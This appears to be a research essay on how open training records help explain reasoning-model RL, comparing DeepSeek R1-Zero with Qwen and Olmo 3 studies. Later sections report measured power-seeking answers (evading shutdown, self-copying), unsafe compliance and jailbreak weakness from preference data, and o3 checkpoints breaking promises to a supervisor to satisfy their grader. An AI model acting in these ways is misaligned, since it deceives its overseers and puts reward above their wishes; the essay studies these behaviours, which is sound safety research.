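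In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clipping. With random rewards, updates that raise and lower a token's probability should cancel out on average. But clipping restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones, which is why the DAPO team had raised the upper limit. The model therefore drifts towards what it already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tended to write code, which happened to help. In another model, the same process could strengthen a useless or harmful habit.

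*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a related account, in which clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, meaning how varied its outputs are.

DeepSeek has not published the clip ratio for R1-Zero's training, so nobody outside the company can tell how strong this bias was in that run. If the ratio was 10, as in R1's first RL stage, the bias would probably have been much weaker than in Shao and colleagues' experiment. A token with a probability of 0.01 could then rise to 0.11 before reaching the limit, compared with 0.012 under the usual ε of 0.2.

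### Did Qwen already know the answers?

Qwen may also have seen the test problems during pretraining, in which case RL might only have made it better at recalling their answers. Shao and colleagues' results give some support to this. On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' knowledge cutoffs, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the gains from other rewards ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. But each AIME has only 30 problems, and the 2025 problems may simply have been harder for the model.

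*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that this kind of contamination makes RL results unreliable. It tests similar rewards, including an inverted one that gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to correct ones. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the mechanism inside the network and identifies layers it associates with a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. However, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards, which would also be true of a question the model had really learned to solve.

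*Exploration vs Exploitation* treats its training data as uncontaminated because the datasets are not among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. The inference is reasonable, but the list may be incomplete, and the model could have seen the test questions even if it had not seen the training questions.

Part of the gain may be neither reasoning nor memory. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several RL papers, including this one, for their baselines. They argue that a model trained with RL should at least beat what its base model can do when the prompt contains a few worked examples. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to prompts, and that even an irrelevant one can sometimes raise its initial score. Three groups' MATH-500 results for this base model show how much the baseline matters:

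| Study | Before RL (%) | After RL with correct rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kou and colleagues | 16.9 | 76.0 |
| Shao and colleagues | 49.4 | 78.5 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 63.6 | 80.2 |

The scores differ by 47 points before RL but by only four after it. Shao and colleagues' model scored 70.8% after RL with random rewards, seven points above what Zeng and colleagues measured without RL. Much of the apparent improvement may have come from the model learning to respond well to a particular prompt.

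These explanations could all be true, and each depends on what Qwen learned before RL. Alibaba has not released the data that would show how much each contributed.

### What a small Qwen model can show about R1-Zero

Runs on small Qwen models can refute general claims. They show that a model can reach high accuracy without GRPO, that a zero-RL recipe can work without DeepSeek's private questions, and that a rise in accuracy does not prove that the rewards were informative. But they can't establish that R1-Zero improved for the same reasons as the Qwen models.

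Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, showed why the base model matters by training small models from scratch. Each model had 100 million weights and learned from 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic problems. The researchers could put the same calculation into different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in schools. They varied how much of one setting the models saw in pretraining, using only the simplest problems from that setting, and then applied the same RL to every model.

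RL failed to teach the model to reason in the unfamiliar setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve even the hardest problems there. The RL was identical, so the difference must have come from pretraining. Someone who saw only the RL data and the finished models could easily have credited the RL for the success or blamed it for the failure.

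V3-Base could be on either side of such a threshold for a given habit, such as admitting a mistake. If a small Qwen model doesn't acquire the habit through RL, V3-Base still might, because it may have been trained on more examples. If the Qwen model does acquire it, the cause may be Qwen's own training data.

The results on random rewards do not mean that R1-Zero's training was equally uninformative. R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME 2024, about six times what Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained from random rewards. It would be surprising if rewards unrelated to the answer could produce a gain that large, though it seems unlikely that anyone will pay to test this on V3-Base. Contamination is harder to dismiss, because AIME 2024 took place before V3-Base's knowledge cutoff of July 2024, and DeepSeek's claim that it filtered test questions out of its data cannot be checked without the corpus.

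Even the effects of individual settings vary between models. Hu and colleagues got the best results on their 7-billion-weight Qwen model without the KL penalty. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed it when training a 104-billion-weight model, and the reward eventually collapsed. They also found that dividing by answer length kept response length constant, while counting every token equally made responses grow. Liu and colleagues had found nearly the opposite on a small Qwen model, where removing the division stopped the excess growth. The setups differ in other ways, so both results may be right, but someone trying to explain R1-Zero's long traces would not know which one applies.

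### A run larger than R1-Zero's

Tang and colleagues, from Ant Group and several Chinese universities, also applied zero-RL to Ling-2.5-1T-Base, which has a trillion weights, using 320 H200 chips. Like DeepSeek, they sampled 16 responses per question and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, but they clipped differently and gradually raised the length limit from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. After its first RL stage, the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero.

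The run reproduced R1-Zero's increases in accuracy and response length at full scale. Tang and colleagues also measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts at a problem succeeded. This rate rose early in training and then levelled off, while the success rate of single attempts kept rising. They conclude that RL first enabled the model to solve new problems and later made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

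They report that the trillion-weight model started verifying its own work spontaneously, whereas the 104-billion-weight model needed a specially designed reward to do so. If this difference is due to size, experiments on a 7-billion-weight model could miss something that happens in a model like R1-Zero. But the larger model may also have retained more examples of verification from its pretraining. Tang and colleagues suspect that its informal remarks, such as "brain fart", came from internet forums in the pretraining data, and it could have learned verification from similar sources.

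The run isn't a repetition of R1-Zero's training, because it did not start from V3-Base. The paper describes the settings and observations in detail, but doesn't list a release of data, code or checkpoints among its contributions. Tang and colleagues lacked computing power, so they ran all their comparisons of algorithms and settings on the smaller model. They therefore have no control run at a trillion weights to show which choice produced the verification.

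### Would anyone have paid for a rerun?

That lack of control runs suggests an objection to blaming DeepSeek's secrecy. If even a company with 320 advanced chips lacks the resources for full-size comparisons, releasing everything might have made little difference.

A single rerun is not especially expensive. DeepSeek reports that training R1-Zero took 101,000 H800 chip-hours, or $202,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The total for R1-Zero, R1 and the fine-tuning data was $294,000. These figures exclude the training of V3-Base, which anyone can download, and failed attempts, which an outside team would have. On 512 chips, the number Hugging Face used to generate its mathematics dataset, training R1-Zero would take just over eight days.

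Training smaller models this way costs far less than training R1-Zero did. The README of *simpleRL reason*, the code behind SimpleRL-Zoo, reports about 15 hours on 16 H100 chips for a model with 7 or 14 billion weights, and a day and a half on 64 chips for one with 32 billion. At DeepSeek's hourly price, the smaller run would cost about $480 and the larger one about $4,600. R1-Zero's training cost about 44 times as much as the larger run.

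A causal comparison requires more than one training run. Suppose researchers want to know whether doubling the length limit at step 8,200 made R1-Zero write "wait" more often. They would train one model with the change and one without it. Any difference between the two could still be due to chance, since RL samples responses at random and small differences can grow during training. They would need to repeat each version, perhaps three times and possibly more for a rare habit, to see whether the versions differed more from each other than runs of the same version did.

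| Comparison | Runs | H800 hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rerun of R1-Zero | 1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Two versions, three runs each | 6 | 606,000 | $1.2 million |
| Original recipe and four variants with one change each, three runs each | 15 | 1,515,000 | $3.0 million |
| Two versions resumed from step 8,200, three runs each | 6 | At least 128,000 | At least $256,000 |

The last row assumes that DeepSeek had released the checkpoint from step 8,200, along with the code and questions. The researchers would then repeat only the remaining 2,200 steps. The estimate uses the average cost per step, but the true cost would be higher because responses were longest near the end. Even so, the checkpoint could save most of the $1.2 million, and all six runs would start from the same model.

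Most university groups could not pay for these comparisons even if DeepSeek had released every file, and cost is probably a large part of why researchers prefer small models. But DeepSeek made the comparisons several times more expensive by withholding the checkpoints, and a laboratory that could afford them would still be testing its own training recipe instead of DeepSeek's.

For a model with 32 billion weights, six runs like those in SimpleRL-Zoo would cost about $28,000. A group with that budget could choose a base model with public pretraining data, search that data for examples of the behavior it wanted to study, and save as many checkpoints as it needed.

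## What safety researchers learned from complete training records

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, has offered such a base model since November 2025, when, as InfoQ (2025) reported, it released Olmo 3 together with the datasets and checkpoints from every stage of training. The paper *Olmo 3* followed in December and also lists the training code and logs. The release includes nearly everything that DeepSeek kept back:

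| Part of training | Released for R1 | Released for Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | None | The 6-trillion-token training mix and the 9-trillion-token pool behind it |
| Fine-tuning examples | A sample | All, including the reasoning traces |
| RL questions | A sample | All |
| Preference data | None | All pairs of preferred and rejected responses |
| Training code | None | Code for every stage |
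| Checkpoints | V3-Base, R1-Zero and R1 | Intermediate and final checkpoints |

After pretraining, Ai2 trained the model on 100 billion tokens of mid-training data and then on long documents. It developed the base model in three directions, including Olmo 3 Think, which writes a reasoning trace before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Ai2 trained both with SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then RL. DPO uses pairs of responses to the same prompt to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

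The third branch, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to RL, as R1-Zero had. Ai2 trained five versions, one each on mathematics, code, instruction following and general requests, and one on a mixture. It removed RL questions that overlapped with the earlier training data, so that a model could not improve merely by recalling answers, as Qwen may have done.

Olmo 3 is much smaller than R1, but the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3.1 Think scored 80.6% on AIME 2024 in Ai2's tests, close to R1's 79.8% in DeepSeek's tests. Kou and colleagues used the Olmo 3 release to trace the word "wait" to mid-training, and other researchers have used it to track behaviour more directly relevant to safety.

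### Power-seeking answers during RL

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested a common worry that RL, by training a model towards an objective, might make it reason more often about means such as gaining resources and avoiding being shut down. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that capable agents with very different goals will want some of the same means.

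The researchers gave 76 tasks to 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. The tasks cover six kinds of behaviour, including evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. In one task, the model manages a team that has fallen behind and must write a progress report for a boss who may replace it. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted responses that scored at least 0.5 as power-seeking. The table shows results for half of the checkpoints.

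| Checkpoint | Power-seeking responses (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 25.0 | 15.8 to 35.5 |
| After DPO | 38.2 | 27.6 to 48.7 |
| RL step 175 | 34.2 | 23.7 to 44.7 |
| RL step 200 | 46.1 | 34.2 to 57.9 |
| RL step 275 | 38.2 | 27.6 to 48.7 |
| RL step 600 | 31.6 | 22.4 to 43.4 |
| RL step 800 | 22.4 | 13.2 to 31.6 |
| End of RL | 11.8 | 5.3 to 19.7 |

Someone with only the SFT checkpoint and the finished model would see the rate fall from 25.0% to 11.8% and miss the rise in between, which began with DPO, before any RL. The peak at step 200 is less certain, because one task changes the rate by 1.3 points and the checkpoints on either side are much lower. The data fit a plateau of about 38% from DPO to step 450, followed by a long decline.

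The measurement also depends heavily on the judge. When Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same responses, its verdicts matched GPT-4o's 68.75% of the time on average, which they call moderate agreement. At step 200, the verdicts matched 55.3% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

The published figures suggest that Gemini flagged almost no responses. After SFT, GPT-4o flagged 25% of the responses, and the two judges agreed on 75%. At the final checkpoint, GPT-4o flagged 11.8%, and they agreed on 88.2%. At both checkpoints, the average gap between the judges' scores equals GPT-4o's average score, as it would if Gemini had scored every response zero. If so, the rise and fall appear only in GPT-4o's scores. The researchers recommend checking a sample with human judges.

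They also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens. A reasoning model's trace can easily run longer than that, so GPT-4o may often have scored a trace without an answer, and a change in how long the model reasons could have shifted the rate.

Alparslan and colleagues tested only two checkpoints of the 32-billion-weight model and found a fall from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end of training. They don't know whether that model's figure also rose at some point. For R1, even this comparison would require the unreleased Dev3 checkpoint.

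Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct mathematics and code give a model little reason to seek power, and that RL may make power-seeking text less likely while leaving the underlying representations in place. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a similar gap between a model's outputs and its representations, though not for power-seeking. Over 2,400 steps of RL on the code version of RL-Zero, the model's accuracy at recalling information from its prompt fell from 59% to 51% in one demanding setting. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, showed no clear decline in how well it recovered the same information. A safety test that scores only outputs could miss something the model still represents.

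### Unsafe answers at twelve checkpoints

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often twelve 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 checkpoints gave substantive help with harmful requests. The requests came from two sets, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and a Claude model labeled each final answer as safe or unsafe.

| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench (%) | Unsafe answers, AILuminate (%) |
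|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, after RL | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Both branches ended up far safer than the base model, but Think gave more unsafe answers than Instruct at each stage. Latif and colleagues warn against blaming this difference on training for reasoning, since the branches also differ in their training data and objectives. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would have to train two models on the same requests and refusals, one with reasoning traces and one without.

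Safety researchers got a cleaner comparison from Qwen3, whose reasoning can be turned on or off without changing the weights. Turning it on raised the rate of unsafe answers at all four model sizes they tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though the increase at the largest size could be due to chance. This experiment needed only open weights. It shows the effect of writing a reasoning trace before answering, but not the effect of the training that taught the model to write one.

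The RL-Zero results are closer to R1-Zero's case. On SORRY-Bench, the five versions gave these rates:

| Training questions | Unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | 10.3 |
| Mixture | 20.2 |
| Code | 25.7 |
| Mathematics | 35.1 |
| General requests | 55.7 |

All five started from the same base model, whose rate was 39.0%, so zero-RL can make a model much safer or considerably less safe, depending on the questions and rewards. The exact differences are uncertain because each figure comes from a single training run and the base model does not reliably answer questions. A researcher who found R1-Zero unsafe could not tell which of its training subjects had contributed to the problem, because DeepSeek released no single-subject runs for comparison.

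Checkpoints can at least rule out some training stages as the source of a weakness. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that Olmo 3 hardly distinguished fabricated statistics from sound ones when it evaluated sources. The weakness was already present after SFT and persisted through DPO and RL, so those later stages did not create it. RL did make the model better at noticing incoherent descriptions of a study's methods.

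DPO looks more likely to have made models less safe. Latif and colleagues found that it increased unsafe answers in both branches, and Alparslan and colleagues measured a rise in power-seeking at the same stage. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that safety-relevant values in Olmo 3 Instruct became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that the model's explanations of its own answers became more useful for predicting its behaviour over the course of post-training.

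### From a training stage to particular examples

These comparisons show when a change happened, but identifying its cause still requires a controlled rerun. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, demonstrates the whole procedure in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* using OLMo 2, the previous generation of Ai2's models.

After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it complied with them if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, but still refused them otherwise. Ai2 did not introduce this fault deliberately, and its release included the checkpoints from before and after DPO and the 378,000 preference pairs used for that stage.

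The researchers first collected prompts on which the two checkpoints behaved differently. For each prompt, they ran both responses through the SFT checkpoint and subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the compliant answer. They averaged these differences to get a direction representing the unwanted change. They then subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred response in every training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely the difference aligned with that direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with an offensive or harmful request and the rejected response refused.

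A ranking of this kind is only a hypothesis about the cause. To test it, they changed the data and repeated DPO from the same SFT checkpoint:

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63 |
| Swap the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs | 78 |
| Remove data generated by the four worst of 20 source models | 84 |

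Removing the pairs did not hurt the model's mathematics or its ability to follow instructions, but swapping the labels made it slightly worse at mathematics. Only the data differed between the runs, so the results are strong evidence that the pairs caused much of the behaviour. Developers can therefore reduce the behaviour by removing the pairs or swapping their labels.

Goodfire's researchers later studied the preference data for Olmo 3. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found in *Anatomy of Post-Training* that models trained on this data were less resistant to jailbreaks than they had been after SFT. Some of the responsible pairs rewarded the model for accepting a fictional setting as an excuse for a harmful request. Ai2 (2026) quotes Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, as saying "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed".

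Goodfire sells a tool based on this work, so it has an interest in presenting it well, but its *Predictive Data Debugging* also describes failures. After preference training, a model gave many more links to sources on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented. The researchers could only partly undo this by changing the data or the training. They had the same difficulty with a model that had learned to flatter users who asked nonsensical questions about physics.

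### When filtering the data does not help

Complete training data doesn't guarantee that researchers will find the cause of a model's behavior. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviors from Olmo 3 by finding and deleting the fine-tuning examples responsible. The behaviors included using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. To save computing power, they fine-tuned the mid-trained model on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the full set, and updated only a small set of added weights.

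Researchers used several methods to rank the training examples by how responsible they were for each of the model's habits, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model. For nearly every habit, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting the 10% ranked as most responsible did not make the model use such wording less. Removing all the bold formatting from the data did not reduce the share of answers with bold type.

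Training on coding problems alone produced most of the same habits. Rosser and Lee therefore suspect that Olmo 3 had already learned them in mid-training, which included chat data, and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out by making the model act as an assistant. Their scaled-down training may have exaggerated this result, since a short run has less chance to teach anything new. But they could form the hypothesis by looking at the mid-training data, and others can test it by changing that data.

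Refusal was the exception. Deleting the highest-ranked examples reduced it, coding problems alone did not produce it, and adding the highest-ranked examples to the coding problems restored it. This suggests that researchers with access to DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would have a good chance of explaining why R1 refuses to write code for Falun Gong. They might not find a source in the examples for R1's habit of restating the task at the start of a trace, because V3-Base could have learned it earlier and almost any set of traces might bring it out.

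### A loss of faithfulness that accuracy concealed

In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) analyzed a training curve and then followed it up with a controlled rerun. They studied latent reasoning, in which a model carries out intermediate steps as activations without writing them down. R1 writes its reasoning as text, so their results don't transfer to it directly. Their models were also much smaller than R1, with 124 million and about 1 billion weights.

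The main task describes in words a network of links and asks which of two destinations a given starting point leads to. Jin and colleagues changed one link in each of 405 problems so that the other destination became correct, and used a search program to verify the new answer. A model that follows the links should change its answer. They measured how often the model did so on the problems it had originally answered correctly.

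One training method, COCONUT, begins with written reasoning and gradually replaces the written steps with latent ones. Between epochs 11 and 20, the smaller model's accuracy on the original problems rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. But over the same period, a smaller share of its correct answers changed when they should have, down from 69.5% to 28.3%. The model was relying less on the links that determined the answer.

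Under a second method, CODI, the model hardly responded to the changes at any point in training. At the checkpoints with the best validation scores, the rates were 16.6% for COCONUT and 3.8% for CODI. Someone who tested only these checkpoints would find that both models mostly ignore the changes, but would not know that the COCONUT model had once responded to them.

COCONUT's loss occurred when training removed the last written steps, but other things also change during training. Jin and colleagues therefore retrained the model with that transition delayed. The loss also came later, which is good evidence that the transition caused it. Supervising the individual latent steps then kept the model more responsive in the later stages. They could run these experiments without a release from another developer because they had trained the models themselves.

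### Checkpoints inside the laboratories

For the largest models, developers have the same advantage over everyone else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) used four unreleased checkpoints from an RL run on OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and related risks.

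The researchers wanted to know whether RL teaches a model to pursue what its grader, the program that scores its outputs, rewards, even against its developer's wishes. Normally one can't tell, because the grader rewards what the developer wants. To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these roles. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task.

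| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion (%) | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40 | 24 |
| Late in RL | 87 | 9 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted than the earlier checkpoint's did. Later checkpoints might simply be better at absorbing documents, so the researchers also wrote documents about harmless matters of coding style and documents that set other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. Later checkpoints were more sensitive to the documents when the grader was one of the two parties, but sensitivity changed little otherwise. The increase was clear in some coding tests and uncertain in others.

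Since the checkpoints come from one RL run, something in that run probably caused the change. The study doesn't include a second run with different rewards or tasks, so there is no way to tell from it which part was responsible. Alparslan and colleagues' curve has the same limitation, but it comes from public checkpoints, so anyone who doubts it can repeat the test or rerun the RL. Nobody can do either with o3 unless OpenAI agrees. OpenAI's measurements of monitorability during its own RL runs also depend on access that outsiders lack.

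The method works on any model researchers can fine-tune. Højmark and colleagues applied it to the open-weights model gpt-oss-120b and found that training the model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Researchers could also test whether R1-Zero shifts towards its grader's preference, but not whether this tendency grew over its 10,400 training steps.

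### How far Olmo 3 is from R1

R1 has about 21 times as many weights as the larger Olmo 3 and 96 times as many as the 7-billion-weight version that most of these studies used. The training recipes also differ. Ai2 deliberately included reasoning traces in mid-training, while DeepSeek says only that V3-Base's corpus happened to contain a lot of reasoning. Each stage of Olmo 3 Think continued from the previous stage's weights, but DeepSeek restarted from V3-Base between Dev2 and Dev3, so a curve drawn through R1's checkpoints would break there.

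The best-supported safety finding from Ai2's models concerns DPO, which R1's training did not include. R1's nearest equivalent to DPO data is the set of preference pairs used to train DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek-V3 judged those pairs, and it might sometimes have rated an answer that complied with a harmful request above one that refused, which would have led the reward model to favour compliance. Searching for such pairs would cost little, since Goodfire ranked all 378,000 of OLMo 2's pairs in about 12 chip-hours, or $30, once it had built its probe. But DeepSeek did not release the pairs, or the step-1,300 checkpoint needed to repeat Goodfire's comparison in full.
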